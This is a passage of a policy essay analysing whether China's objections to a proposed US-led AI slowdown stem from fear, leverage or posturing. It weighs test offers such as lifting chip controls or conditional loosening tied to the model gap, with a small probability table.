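By November, China had still not faced the one test that would separate the two complaints, a proposal to slow both countries while leaving China's chip supply alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the third step had become coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei praised the new incident channel but kept the condition that Beijing had objected to.

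Suppose Washington offered to limit the pace of American and Chinese laboratories equally and to lift the chip controls. The analyst starts with the usual probabilities for the motive behind Beijing's objection, which are 0.40 for fear, 0.35 for leverage and 0.25 for playing to an audience. The analyst then guesses that Beijing would accept the offer with probability 0.7 if its motive is fear, 0.6 if it is leverage and 0.3 if it is playing to an audience.

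| Beijing's reply | Fear | Leverage | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Refuses | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

If China accepted an offer of chips in exchange for limits on AI, that would be weak evidence of whether it had objected out of fear or for leverage, because almost any government would like more chips. A refusal would be more informative, suggesting that the controls had never been the main obstacle, and that Beijing wanted to keep racing, did not believe in the danger or found the accusation more useful than the chips. The reasons for a refusal would also matter. If China accepted the limits but rejected evaluators inside its laboratories, it might be hiding weakness, as Khrushchev later said he had been.

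A smaller concession might reveal more. Washington could leave the existing controls in place but promise to loosen them automatically if the gap between the two countries' best models grew beyond an agreed size. A government that feared permanent inferiority would value that promise much more than one that wanted chips now or an assurance of no sanctions over distillation. To screen for that fear, Washington would have Beijing choose between the promise and one of those other benefits. The gap would be hard to measure, since a Chinese laboratory could hold back its best model to make it look wider. Both sides would need to agree on tests that neither could easily fail on purpose.

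Even without an offer, Amodei or an American official could drop the language about widening the lead when calling for a slowdown. That would concede nothing on chips, and comparative risk assessment, the method the presidential board proposed in 1990, favours steps that risk so little. If the Global Times still described the slowdown as containment in the same words, the essay's China passages probably did not provoke the charge.

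Most of the evidence that would settle whether China's objections reflect fear or bargaining is unavailable. It includes the instructions to the Chinese delegation, the arguments inside the government over the H200, and any internal study of what an equal slowdown would do to companies such as DeepSeek. Such a study would be the most valuable, because a government that feared being locked into a trailing position would have asked someone to work out how far behind it would be.
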